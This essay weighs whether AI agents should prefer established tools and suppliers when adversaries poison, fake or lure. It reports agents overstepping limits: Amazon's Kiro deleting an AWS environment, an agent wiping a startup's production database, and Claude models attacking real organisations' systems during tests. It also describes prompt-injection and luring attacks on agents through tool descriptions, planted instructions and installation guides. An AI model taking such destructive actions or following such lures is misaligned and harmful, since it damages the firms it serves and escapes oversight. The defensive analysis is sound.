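# Should AI agents prefer established routes in adversarial environments?

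## What counts as an established route, and what an adversary can do to it

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking a series of actions with tools, such as installing software, opening web pages, paying a supplier or sending a message. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, usually chooses each action after reading the result of the last one. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) point out in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* that nobody sets the steps in advance, and that the same agent may take different steps each time it does the same task. So an agent regularly has to choose between several ways of doing a job, often with nobody watching.

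A route is the sequence of actions, tools and counterparties an agent uses to complete a task. An established route is one that many earlier actors have used, with few known harms. Developers could train agents to choose such routes unless there is good reason not to, and Anthropic's guidance for its Claude models already leans towards conventional behaviour. It is hard to tell whether this trained disposition, a route preference, makes agents safer when somebody is trying to profit from the agents' choices.

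### Tools, counterparties and procedures

Most of the evidence concerns software tools. Programmers publish reusable code in packages, and a program that relies on a package has a dependency on it. *SOK* (2026), a survey of attacks on the data and tools that agents draw on, treats a tool as a delegated capability, meaning code that acts on the agent's behalf with limited authority. The agent has to find the tool, fetch its code and run it, and an attacker can interfere at any of these stages. Agents often have to choose which packages to use. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2025) counted 3,988 different outside packages in 7,888 code changes that agents had proposed. *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* (2026) notes that coding agents add outside packages without explicit instruction.

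Counterparties are the people and firms an agent deals with, such as a supplier with a long record or a well-known booking site. Agents already prefer some counterparties to others. *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 agent models on shopping, accommodation and scholarly search, comparing items that met the same requirements and stood at the same place in the list. Every model preferred some sites and avoided others. Most preferred Booking.com, and half avoided Expedia. The researchers then looked at pairs in which one item met one requirement fewer and the agent chose only one of the two. When the worse item came from a preferred site and the better item from a disfavoured one, agents chose the worse item 68% of the time (the median across models and domains). When the sites were reversed, the figure was 2%. The study measured how well items met the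 request, not how safe the sellers were, so it doesn't show that these preferences are prudent. But it does mean that a developer who trains a route preference is replacing an accidental one.

Procedures are the third kind of route. A company may require two people to approve a change to a live system, or a purchasing department may ask for a written quote before it pays. The route is the order of the steps and the people who approve them, regardless of which software carries them out.

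Suppose a firm asks an agent to connect its calendar to its email so that clients get a message when a meeting moves. The agent can install an add-on that thousands of firms use, install one that is a few weeks old and looks simpler, or write its own code. All three would probably pass a test in which one client gets one message.

Real agents do take the last option and write their own code. Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses*, a study by a firm that sells such benchmarks to tool vendors, gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 ordinary requests that named no product. The model wrote its own code in 21.4% of its choices, and in 34% of those about email, yet it picked the payment company Stripe 21 times out of 21. In one run it built a substitute for a commercial service, and its stated reason was that the service needed an account and keys that only a human could create. Home-made code is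 an awkward case for anyone who wants agents to stick to established routes, because no outside publisher can slip anything into it but it has no history of use.

### Popular, proven safe, permitted, cautious

People who recommend the established route tend to have several virtues in mind at once, and the virtues come apart.

- A route is popular if many others use it.
- It is proven safe if it has a record of use in which people looked for harm and found little.
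- It is permitted if whoever is in charge has authorised it.
- It is cautious if a failure would do little damage and somebody could undo it.

An established route is popular by definition and has at least some claim to be proven safe. It may lack the other two altogether.

Popular but unsafe routes are easy to find. *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026) describes eight malicious packages that attackers had been publishing since August 2023 on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript code. A download count records that people fetched the code, possibly long before anyone examined it. A route can also have a good record with only one user, such as a script that an accountant's office has run every night for ten years, with a clerk checking the output each morning.

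Valid provenance, a signed record of where and how software was built, does not guarantee that the software is safe. Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reported ten malicious versions of one package, all with valid provenance. Agents also sometimes choose versions already known to be vulnerable. Singla, Çakar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, examined 117,062 dependency changes by agents and humans and found that agents selected such versions 2.46% of the time.

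A route can also be permitted without being established. In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro encountered a fault in an Amazon Web Services system and decided to delete the environment and recreate it, according to accounts that Gizmodo relayed from the Financial Times. An outage followed. Kiro normally needs two people to approve its changes, but it had the same unusually broad permissions as the engineer it was working with. Amazon told the Financial Times that this was "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue", according to The Decoder, and Fortune (2026) reports that the company has since called it user error. Even if Amazon is right, the agent's permissions allowed a reckless action.

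A working password also doesn't amount to permission. In April 2026 a coding agent destroyed the live database of a startup, PocketOS, along with its backups. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that access tokens with broad permissions let the agent reach from a test system into production, where a single command could wipe everything without confirmation. Nobody had meant to authorise the deletion. Even when each action is permitted, a sequence of them can cause harm, and permission usually attaches to single actions. Kaptein and colleagues give the example of an agent that may read a database and may send email. Each action is harmless alone, but together they are enough to leak the database.

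Finally, a cautious action can be uncommon or even forbidden. The calendar agent could send every message to a test inbox for a week before any client sees one. Perhaps no other firm has done it quite that way, but the worst outcome is a wasted week. If the agent instead copied all client records to a private drive before starting, it would guard against losing them but might well break the firm's data rules.

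### What an adversary can do

An adversary is a person or program that changes what an agent encounters or reads in order to profit from the agent's choices. It can do this without tampering with the model. According to The Decoder, a Google DeepMind study of traps for agents treats the agent's whole information environment as a potential threat.

What separates an adversary from bad luck is that it reacts. Ortega and Legg (2018), in *Modeling Friends and Foes*, make this precise with a slot machine that has two arms. In each round the machine secretly puts a reward behind one arm, and the player wins by pulling that arm. One player flips a coin every time. Another follows a fixed plan, 500 pulls of the first arm and then 500 of the second. Both pull each arm about equally often, so against an indifferent machine they do equally well. A reactive machine places the reward at z with probability

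P(z) ∝ Q(z) · exp(β · U(z)),

where Q(z) is the placement it would use if it ignored the player, U(z) is what the player can expect to win if the reward is at z, and β is the machine's attitude: zero for indifferent, positive for friendly, negative for hostile. For the most hostile machine in the experiment (β = −2, with Q at 40% and 60%), the formula gives the coin-flipper 50 wins in 100 and the planner about 13.

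A route preference is a fixed plan, so the result, taken alone, counts against it. Ortega and Legg say that hostile machines push players towards randomising. But β also captures how far the adversary can react, which may differ between routes. Anyone can upload a new package, but getting harmful code into one that thousands of firms rely on generally takes a stolen account or a long deception. Much of the case for established routes rests on that difference in difficulty, which is an empirical matter.

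Adversaries have four moves open to them, and a route preference bears on each one differently.

An adversary can put a harmful program on a little-used route and wait for an agent to run it. After OpenAI released a tool for removing personal information from documents, somebody uploaded a copy to the model-sharing site Hugging Face that had the same description and functions but also loaded a program for stealing information. Xu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *SINGED*, built an experiment around that incident. They gave agents routine jobs and three similarly named programs for each. One of the three did something forbidden, such as sending data out, but all three produced the correct output, so the user would have noticed nothing. Agents ran the harmful program in 27 of 60 trials when it was listed first and never when it was listed lower, though in a repeat of the experiment they ran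 it once when it was listed second.

A preference for established routes should help here, since a new impostor has few users. Xu and colleagues' experiment does not test this, because they matched the candidates' descriptions and metadata, so the agents could not compare track records. The preference also cannot help when no established option is available. Xu and colleagues found that seven models that never ran the harmful program when they had alternatives ran it in 55 of 175 tests when it was the only one offered.

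The adversary's second move is luring, which means persuading the agent to leave the usual route without tampering with the route itself. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) offered models two identical tools and changed only the description of one. Adding a sentence that called the tool the most effective for the purpose and told the model to use it whenever possible raised GPT-4.1's use of it more than sevenfold. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) found a similar weakness in newer models. Two small GPT-5.4 models gave checkable claims no more weight than empty praise, and that praise could draw them to tools unable to do the job. *It's a TRAP!*, by Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025), presents a benchmark for persuasion that diverts web agents from their tasks. Installation guides can also lure agents. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026)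 found that coding agents follow them without questioning package names, sources or versions, although the same models detect the attack when asked to look. A preference for established routes could help an agent resist luring, provided it relies on evidence that the adversary does not write.

The third move, poisoning, makes a preference for established routes a liability. A poisoned route is one that an adversary has made harmful, whether or not it was safe before, and adversaries gain the most by poisoning busy routes. TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* reports that in August 2026 attackers took over GitHub accounts tied to popular libraries, including Keyv and Cacheable, and infected more than 1,300 npm packages. *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported the same month that Amazon had linked a surge of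 such attacks to a North Korean group that hid malware in software used by millions of developers every week.

If an attacker hijacks a popular calendar add-on, the harm reaches every firm whose agent installs the hijacked version, but not a firm whose agent wrote its own code. This is correlated loss, harm that strikes many agents at once because they all made the same choice, and shared information makes it more likely. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) warns that when many agents consult one central rating of tools, an attacker who corrupts the rating sways all of them at once.

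Lastly, an adversary can manufacture a reputation. It can fake or buy signs of popularity or trust, or build up trust in order to betray it. In *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub*, He, Kapravelos and colleagues (2024) searched five and a half years of activity on the code-sharing site, where users award stars to projects they like. They found 6.0 million suspected fake stars, most of them promoting short-lived malware. Such signals affect some models more than others. In the experiments by Faghih and colleagues, GPT-4.1's rate of correct use was 57.9% for a tool with a claim that over 100,000 users trusted it, against 45.0% for an otherwise identical rival. The claim had little effect on the smaller Qwen2.5-7B.

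One real case is close to the calendar example. In September 2025, a package called "postmark-mcp" offered to let AI assistants send email through the mail service Postmark, which had nothing to do with it. Postmark says the impostor built trust over 15 versions, then added code that secretly copied every email to an outside server. Koi, the security firm that found it, describes a developer with a real name and a profile full of legitimate projects, and colleagues recommending the tool to one another. ITPro's *A malicious MCP server is silently stealing user emails* put its downloads at 1,500 a week. The package may have had a clean record for only two days, since ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the first upload to 15 September and the harmful version to 17 September.

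Faking popularity would not fool an agent that ignored popularity, though other tricks might. Training agents to value wide use makes convincing fakes more valuable to attackers, and ClawHub, a marketplace for agent add-ons, has already had cases of such fakes.

### A strong claim and a weak one

The proposal can mean that an agent should always prefer the established route (the strong form) or that it should do so by default, subject to checks (the weak form).

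The strong form is simple to state and audit, but it would send the calendar agent to the popular add-on on the night of the hijack. It is also ambiguous, because packages change. The established route could be the add-on itself or the particular version that thousands of firms have run for a year. The harmful release of "postmark-mcp" was new code under a familiar name, which suggests that a track record belongs to a version. But staying on old versions has its own risks. *YUL* (2026) cites a finding that security issues are four times as likely in systems with outdated dependencies as in those kept current, and it quotes advice to coding agents from an industry guide to "prefer the latest stable release". An agent cannot follow that advice and also insist on code that many others have already tried.

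Kaptein and colleagues caution that constraints can push agents onto paths that nobody anticipated, so a rigid rule may also backfire. If the rule forbids the new add-on and the popular one requires a key that only a human can issue, the agent may well write its own code, which is the least established option.

The weak form avoids these results only if its checks catch hijacked favourites and bought reputations, and if an adversary can't persuade the agent to skip them. The calendar agent, for example, should start from the widely used add-on and then check whether the version on offer today is the one that earned the track record.

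## Comparing the dangers of established and unfamiliar routes

Preferring established routes by default makes sense only if leaving them is more dangerous than staying on them. Nobody seems to have measured both dangers on the same tasks, so comparing them requires combining separate pieces of evidence and doing some arithmetic. Much of the evidence about leaving the established route concerns software packages that don't exist.

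### Packages that models invent

A language model that writes code sometimes recommends a package nobody has published. An attacker can send the model typical requests, note the package names it invents and publish harmful code under one of them. When the model invents that name again for another user, that user installs the attacker's program. Security researchers call this slopsquatting. The attack takes few resources because anyone with an email address can publish on npm or on PyPI, the main public registry for Python code, and neither registry reviews first uploads.

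In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models to measure how often the models named packages that did not exist. On average, these made up at least 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models and 21.7% of those named by open-source models. The models invented 205,474 different package names.

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put the same prompts to five newer models in April 2026 and checked the names against the live registries in November. The models invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned, roughly the same rate as the better commercial models in 2024. All five invented the same 104 names, so an attacker who registers one of them can reach customers of several AI companies at once.

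Attackers have used few of these opportunities so far. Of 2,282 package names that the models invented, somebody had registered 25 about six months later, and at least one of the 25 carried malware. If 4% of package mentions are invented names and 1% of those names get registered, about one mention in 2,500 leads to a newly registered package, which may be harmless. This estimate is rough because attackers would presumably pick the names that models repeat most. Churilov also found at least 23 names that the models still suggest although the registries had removed malware published under them.

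Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, studied what happens when a user asks for a code repository by name and leaves the model to supply its owner. Six models got the owner wrong 0.9% of the time for five famous repositories created between 2013 and 2018, and 92.4% of the time for ten repositories created in 2025. The newer repositories were popular too, since all had appeared on GitHub's list of trending projects and most had more than 10,000 stars. Being in the models' training data seems to have protected the older ones. An agent that takes "established" to mean "popular this month" would therefore lose much of this protection. However, the models in this study worked from memory, whereas an agent can look things up.

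One coding assistant reached the right repository in 93.4% of the runs in which it searched the web first and in 0.9% of the runs in which it didn't. It skipped the search about a third of the time. Spira and colleagues then registered one of the wrong addresses and left mock-malicious instructions there. Across six coding assistants, the attack worked from start to finish in 20% to 65% of trials.

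Search helps less with skills, small bundles of written instructions that teach an agent a task. In *Skills That Don't Exist*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) sent 15,000 requests to 12 systems, most of which could search the web. On average, 36.9% of the distinct skill names that the systems recommended did not exist. Many of the invented names included the name of a familiar product, so a search returned plenty of results without showing that anyone had published such a skill. Giving the systems real registry entries to work from cut the invented share from 40.8% to 3.2%. It also made them less useful, and even the best-defended system named the right skill only about one time in six.

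Checking that a package exists is also not enough. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) built a detector for invented Python packages and applied it to the output of coding models small enough to run locally. Half of the names it flagged were already on PyPI as poor-quality lookalikes of well-known projects.

Agents can even start using an invented package name before anyone has registered it. Aikido, a security firm, traced the name "react-codeshift", which combines the names of two real packages, to a batch of 47 machine-written skills. Nobody had planted the name, but agents were already trying to run the package. An Aikido researcher claimed the name in January 2026, before an attacker did.

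These findings favour the established route, but only because the harm comes from getting a package's name wrong. An agent could avoid slopsquatting even with a little-used package, provided the package was real and the agent confirmed its address with the publisher. Familiar packages also need care. Singla and colleagues found that the dependency changes agents made worsened security overall.

### Routes that nobody authorised

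An agent that leaves the usual route can also do harm without an adversary. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, July 2026) reports that Claude models entered the real systems of three organisations during tests of the models' hacking ability. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

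Anthropic first described these incidents as closer to operational failures. In September, after finding a fourth case, it revised that judgement and named two faults in the models. They tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real, and they continued with the task when doing so could cause harm. Researchers re-ran one model from points partway through its incident and gave it clearer signs that it was on the real internet. Its actions barely changed until the evidence was unambiguous. A different model had recognised its target as a real company and attacked anyway. It attacked much less often when researchers added hints that nobody had authorised the attack.

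These incidents were rare and happened in an unusual setting. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as severe, and Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks the model to attack anything. The incidents also can't be used to estimate how often unfamiliar routes cause harm, because nobody counted how often agents improvised harmlessly. But they do show a gap in the proposal: a preference for established routes only guides how an agent finishes a task, and an agent that presses on regardless may need to learn that it can leave the task unfinished. Anthropic's newer tests include an exercise whose only solution lies outside the permitted scope.

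### Risk per use and total harm

For routes that somebody may poison, a simple formula makes the comparison explicit:

risk per use = poisonings per year × exposure window as a fraction of a year.

The exposure window is the time between the poisoning of a route and the moment somebody finds and stops the harm. Multiplying the number of poisonings per year by the length of this window in years gives roughly the share of the year during which the route is harmful, which is also the chance that a use at a random moment falls in a harmful period. The formula assumes that poisonings rarely overlap, that every use during the window does harm, and that all harms are equally bad.

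Here are two invented routes, a busy one and a quiet one.

| | Route A | Route B |
|---|---|---|
| Uses per week | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Poisonings per year | 1 | 0.2 |
| Exposure window | 4 hours | 60 days |
| Risk per use | 0.046% | 3.3% |
| Harmed uses per poisoning | about 24,000 | about 8,600 |
| Harmed uses per year, on average | about 24,000 | about 1,700 |

Attackers poison A five times as often, but each use of A is about 70 times safer because somebody notices the poisoning within hours instead of months. A still has about 14 times as many harmed uses a year, because it has so many more users.

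An agent choosing a route for one job should look at the risk per use. If all of B's users moved to A and nothing else changed, A would gain about 24 harmed uses a year and B would lose 1,700. If A's traffic scattered over a thousand routes like B, harmed uses would rise from 24,000 a year to about 1.7 million, across some 200 separate poisonings. A's large number of harmed uses is a good reason to spend money on defending A, but it doesn't make A a bad choice for an agent.

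The conclusion is sensitive to the exposure window. B would be as safe as A if somebody caught its poisonings within 20 hours. Attackers would have to poison A 72 times a year to make it as dangerous as B.

Both inputs depend on traffic. A busy route attracts attackers because one success reaches many victims. Traffic also speeds up detection, since more people can notice odd behaviour and more security firms scan the code. Suppose, roughly, that poisonings per year grow with traffic n as nᵃ, while the exposure window shrinks as n⁻ᵇ. Risk per use then varies as n^(a−b), so popularity makes a route safer if b is larger than a and more dangerous if b is smaller. The invented numbers above correspond to a of about 0.23 and b of about 0.85, which is why A is so much safer. The theory doesn't fix those values, so whether popularity helps is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between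 npm packages and hotel suppliers, for example.

Quick detection also makes a busy route less attractive to attackers. A is a thousand times busier than B, but one poisoning of A harms fewer than three times as many uses because it is detected so much sooner. An attacker who cares only about the number of victims should prefer B if poisoning A takes more than about three times the resources, which it may well do. Spira and colleagues describe the same trade-off for planting malicious instructions. An obscure page is easy to set up but reaches few agents, while a popular one usually requires breaking into a secured server. Invented names let attackers escape this trade-off, because they bring traffic meant for a popular project to an address that anyone can register.

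It would be hard to estimate a and b well. Compromises of popular packages become public, but a poisoned package with a thousand users may never be noticed, so published counts probably understate the danger of little-used routes. Agents could also weaken the link between traffic and detection. If they add a million uses a week and nobody reads the output, attackers gain victims with little added risk of being noticed. An estimate made when most users were human programmers may not hold once most of them are agents.

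### When an adversary can poison only one route

The formula uses a fixed rate of poisoning. But an adversary who watches what agents do can choose to poison the routes they use, which makes a predictable agent easier to target.

Suppose an adversary can poison route A or route B but not both, and must choose before seeing which one the agent will use on a given job. The agent loses 2 if it uses a poisoned A, 8 if it uses a poisoned B, and nothing if it uses a clean route. The loss is larger for B because the harm lasts longer before anyone finds it. The agent uses A with probability p, and the adversary knows p.

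If the adversary poisons A, the agent's expected loss is 2p. If it poisons B, the loss is 8(1 − p). A hostile adversary picks whichever is larger. An agent that always uses A therefore loses 2 per job, and one that always uses B loses 8. The agent does best by making the two losses equal:

2p = 8(1 − p), so p = 0.8.

Using A 80% of the time reduces the expected loss to 1.6, whichever route the adversary poisons. Ortega and Legg found the same benefit of unpredictability with their slot machine, but here the best mixture uses the safer route most of the time.

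The saving from mixing routes is modest and easily lost. Taking A 90% of the time gives a loss of 1.8, compared with 2 for always taking A. At 75% the loss is back to 2, and at 70% it rises to 2.4. A designer who is unsure of the losses should therefore err towards the established route.

Mixing stops helping when the adversary can poison both routes. The 80/20 agent then loses 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 8 = 3.2, while an agent that stays on A loses 2. The same happens if the adversary can see the agent's choice before acting, or can poison a component that both routes share. If the chance that the adversary can poison both routes is r, the 80/20 agent's loss is 1.6 + 1.6r, so mixing beats staying on A only when r is below one in four.

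The work a route ordinarily takes also matters. If each use of B takes 2 extra units of work, even when B is clean, mixing no longer has an advantage.

The game also assumes that an attack is always under way and that the adversary responds to the agent's habits. If poisonings happen at fixed rates, as in the table, sending a fifth of the jobs to B raises the average risk per use from 0.046% to about 0.7%. Fixed rates closely approximate attacks by a criminal who hijacks any account with a weak password, but the game better describes an attacker who has studied one bank's purchasing agent for a month.

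### When every copy makes the same choice

The comparison so far has used average losses, which don't show how likely losses are to happen together. If 100 agents each have a 1% chance of being harmed, the expected number harmed is one, whether or not the harms are connected. If the harms are independent, the chance that more than ten agents are harmed at once is below one in 100 million. But if the harm would come through a package that all the agents depend on, there is a 1% chance that all 100 are harmed. This difference matters to a firm that could absorb ten losses but not 100.

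Computer security researchers debated this question long before there were AI agents. In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) warned that Microsoft's near-monopoly in operating systems exposed most of the world's computers to the same attacks at the same time. They cited Nimda and Slammer, two worms that had spread quickly because almost every machine they reached had the same weaknesses. Their central distinction is between redundancy and diversity. A spare computer protects against a random fault, but an organisation needs machines that differ to protect against an attack that can reach both the original and the spare. The essay's publisher was a trade association that had warned of software monopolies during the American antitrust case against Microsoft, though the association said that it and the researchers had reached their conclusions independently.

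The argument also applies to agents that all install the same add-on. However, replacing a popular operating system with a less popular one changes which attacks succeed but doesn't guarantee that fewer do. Diversity limits the size of the largest loss but may make small losses more frequent.

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, argue that shared methods can do damage even when nothing goes wrong. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool, in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates itself, with its own independent errors, or use an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. When both use the algorithm, the firm that goes second must take the algorithm's second choice. With separate rankings, it would often still get its own first choice, who can be a better hire on average than the algorithm's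 second choice. Under two fairly natural conditions, there is always some level of accuracy at which each firm does best to adopt the algorithm, whatever the other does, even though both would do better if neither adopted it.

This result depends on candidates being scarce, since a firm that hires someone removes that person from the pool. Software packages remain available to everyone after an agent installs them, so the model applies poorly to software. It applies better to suppliers with limited stock, where agents that share a ranking will compete for the same seller's goods. Even there the damage may be small. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) bounded the loss in the hiring market it modeled and concluded that monoculture there posed no grave risk to overall welfare.

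Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, study identical copies directly. Their subject isn't security but how agents settle conflicts between finishing a task and following a rule of conduct. In each generation the environment rewards one of the two actions, and it is the same action for every copy. Copies that took it multiply, and the rest disappear. Suppose the environment rewards the task 80% of the time. A single copy does best by always choosing the task, but if all the copies do so, they die out together the first time the environment rewards conduct. If a share f of the copies chooses the task, the population's long-run growth rate is

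log m + 0.8 log f + 0.2 log(1 − f),

where m is the number of new copies that each successful one leaves. This is highest at f = 0.8. An average copy then succeeds only 68% of the time instead of 80%, yet the population grows fastest. (The 80% here is how often the environment rewards the task. It has nothing to do with the 80% in the poisoning game, which came from the ratio of the two costs.)

Splitting helps only because the copies share the risk. If each copy faced its own separate draw, always choosing the task would be best for the population too. With an even chance that the draw is shared, the best share of copies choosing the task rises from 80% to 88%. The model also assumes that a copy that chooses wrongly leaves no descendants. This resembles a company that one bad night would put out of business, but is a poor guide for one that can restore its systems from a backup the next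 morning. Such a company can send more of its agents down the safer route.

How alike are real agents? Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured the correlation ρ between the errors of agents running the same model and converted it into an equivalent number of independent agents:

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

Ten agents with a correlation of 0.70 are equivalent to only about 1.4 independent agents. Adding more agents barely helps, because the equivalent number can't exceed one divided by the correlation, which is 1.43 here. Mixing model families lowered the correlation to 0.40, which made ten agents equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Part of the similarity came from training on pairs of better and worse answers, which raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 in one small model. These were fairly small open models answering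 two-choice questions, so the numbers may not carry over to choosing packages. The direction of the effect still matters, because a route preference is meant to make agents choose alike.

Buying models from several companies may provide less diversity than it seems to. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found, in simulated financial markets, that two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated than two weak models from the same one. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) warns that a large model's weaknesses can pass unnoticed to smaller models trained to imitate it. However, Jo (2026) showed in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that estimates of monoculture can almost vanish when the analyst changes the baseline for what independent behaviour would look like. That objection has less force for routes,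 because a firm can count how many of its agents run the same version of the same package.

Leaving the established route doesn't guarantee diversity, either. All five of Churilov's models invented the same 104 names, none of which belongs to an established package, so models from four companies share this weakness. Agents told to avoid popular packages might well avoid them in the same way.

A fleet also needs protection against harm that spreads inside it. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) proves that, under a standard class of risk measures, enlarging a fleet dilutes harms specific to single agents but not a shock that hits every agent at once. It also notes that agents sharing tools or passwords can pass a compromise to each other.

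Spreading agents across routes can be more dangerous than keeping them together if one compromised agent can do as much damage as all of them. If 100 agents each use route A once at the same moment, there is a 0.046% chance that all are compromised, and otherwise none are. If each agent instead uses its own quiet route like B, about three will be compromised on average, and the chance of at least one is about 96%. If the agents are well separated, some firms might accept that to avoid losing all of them together. But if the agents share a password to the customer database, one compromised agent is as bad as 100, so spreading out raises the chance of that harm from 0.046% to about 96%.

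A firm can limit its largest loss with a much smaller downside by dividing its agents between two established routes. If it put 50 agents on A and 50 on an equally safe route, it would lose some agents about twice as often as before, but the chance of losing all 100 at once would fall to around one in five million. That figure holds only if the routes fail independently, and two popular calendar add-ons may well depend on the same package.

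## Reading a safety record and setting a waiting period

Thousands of firms have used the popular calendar add-on. Suppose none has reported harm. Records like this are the main evidence an agent has that a route is safe. A short calculation shows how strong that evidence can be.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose that every use of a route has the same chance p of doing harm and that the uses are independent. The chance that n uses in a row do no harm is then (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks as p grows. Setting it to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

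(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

If a route has had no failures in n independent uses, its failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The limit is about 1% after 300 failure-free uses and 0.1% after 3,000.

"95% confidence" means that if the true rate were above the limit, a record this long would be clean less than 5% of the time. The limit is an upper bound rather than an estimate, so the true rate for a route with 300 clean uses may be far below 1%. But short records are weak evidence of safety. If 100 firms have each used a new add-on once without trouble, it could still harm about one user in 33.

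### Why real records prove less

Uses of the same route are rarely independent. Route B, the quiet route in the earlier comparison, has 1,000 uses a week. Attackers poison it once every five years, for 60 days at a time, so its long-run risk per use is 3.3%. Yet there is about a 94% chance that all 6,500 uses in any six and a half weeks are clean. Applying the rule of three to that clean record would put the risk below 0.046%, a bound about 70 times too low.

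Years are a better unit than uses for measuring a route's safety record. A poisoning harms every use inside its exposure window and none outside it, so 6,500 uses are not 6,500 separate tests. If a route has gone t years without a poisoning, we can be 95% confident that its poisoning rate is below 3/t a year. Showing that attackers poison B less than once in five years would therefore take 15 years without a poisoning, and npm dates only from 2010.

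Harm that nobody notices also flatters a record. If people notice only a share d of the harms, the limit rises from 3/n to 3/(dn). With one harm in ten noticed, 3,000 apparently clean uses support a limit of 1% instead of 0.1%. Malware that steals passwords is built to go unnoticed. The Hacker News' *Malicious npm Package indexed-btree Hid Its Loader in Runtime Code Before Removal* (2026) describes a package that logged millions of downloads. Its authors had put the harmful part in code that runs when a program uses the package, and so avoided the scripts that run during installation. (Attackers can also fake download counts.)

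Strictly, each new release starts again from zero uses, although some evidence carries over if the same people maintain mostly the same code. But little may carry over. In August 2026, attackers poisoned keyv, a data-storage library with about 150 million downloads a week. Likhith (2026), in *ChainDrop npm Worm*, compared the harmful version with the one before it and found that every compiled file was identical. The attackers had added two files and a few lines of configuration, one of which ran the malware during installation. The library's own code was still as good as its record suggested, but that did not make the new version safe to install.

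Finally, the rule holds only if p stays the same, and an adversary can keep it at zero until the record has earned enough trust to exploit. Heffner, in a blog post on when to install updates, notes that the person who hid a back door in xz, a compression tool used throughout Linux, first spent two to three years building trust. More clean uses would not have revealed that person's intentions. A purchasing agent has the same problem with a supplier who fills 300 small orders honestly and then disappears with the payment for a large one. The rule of three doesn't account for the size of a failure, so the agent should treat an unusually large order, or a change of bank details, much like a new version.

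A safety record is therefore weak evidence of whether somebody will poison a route next month. An agent has more control over its exposure, because it can wait before using a new release. Whether waiting works depends on how quickly people discover the poisoning.

### How long poisoned packages stayed available

In the best-known recent attacks, the malicious packages were available for only a few hours. In August 2025, attackers published versions of Nx, a tool for building large software projects, that stole secrets from the machines that installed them. Datadog Security Labs, the research team of a monitoring company, says the packages were live for around four hours and that it took another hour to cut off the attacker's access. A month later, an attacker tricked an npm maintainer into giving up a password and added malicious code to chalk, debug and about a dozen other packages. GitHub's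 *The case for a cooldown* says these packages had more than 2 billion combined downloads a week and that the malicious versions were available for roughly two hours.

Harmful releases of LiteLLM, a Python package that lets a program call models from many AI companies, followed in March 2026. Schneider reports in *Dependency cooldowns* that these releases contained a three-stage program for collecting credentials and were gone within hours.

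A week later an attacker hijacked the account of a maintainer of axios, a library for fetching data over the web with about 100 million downloads a week. Tafani-Dereeper (2026) dates the attack from 00:21 to 03:25 UTC on 31 March. The two harmful versions of axios contained no malware but required a second package, "plain-crypto-js", which gave the attacker remote control of the machine. According to Patch Day Alert's *Three hours was the good outcome*, a scanner run by the security firm Socket flagged that package within six minutes, but the attacker still published the axios release 15 minutes later. An exposure window includes the time it takes to act on a warning, and acting on one can take much longer than producing it.

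On 11 May 2026 an attacker published 84 harmful versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a family of libraries for building websites. One of the packages had more than 12.7 million downloads a week. All 84 versions carried valid provenance, so they passed a check that many developers relied on. CybelAngel's *TanStack Npm Supply-Chain Attack* calls this the first documented case of its kind on npm.

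According to the project's own account, which traeai's *Postmortem* reproduces, the attacker proposed a change to the code, and an automatic test ran the proposed code before anyone had approved it. That code left tampered files in temporary storage that the project's release system also used. About eight hours later, the release system loaded them. The malware then read a short-lived publishing credential from the machine's memory and used it to upload the packages to npm.

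An outside researcher reported the attack about half an hour after the first harmful versions appeared. Removing them took hours longer because npm doesn't let publishers withdraw a package that other packages depend on, so npm's security team had to step in. TanStack's developers felt lucky that the malware broke the project's tests, which made the attack easier to spot. They thought a more careful attacker might have gone unnoticed for hours longer.

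The largest of these attacks is ChainDrop, a worm that began with the npm package keyv on 4 August 2026. The harmful version appeared at 09:35 UTC, the first public alarm came at 10:17, and npm restored the earlier version at about 11:15. By then the worm was using credentials stolen from each victim to publish itself in that victim's packages. Likhith counted 444 infected packages and 2,212 infected versions on the first day. Muncaster (2026) put the affected packages' combined reach at two billion monthly installs. Less popular packages took longer to clean up. At 18:10, more than seven hours after the worm had reached the firms Picsart and Deliveroo, harmful versions of their packages were still the default download.

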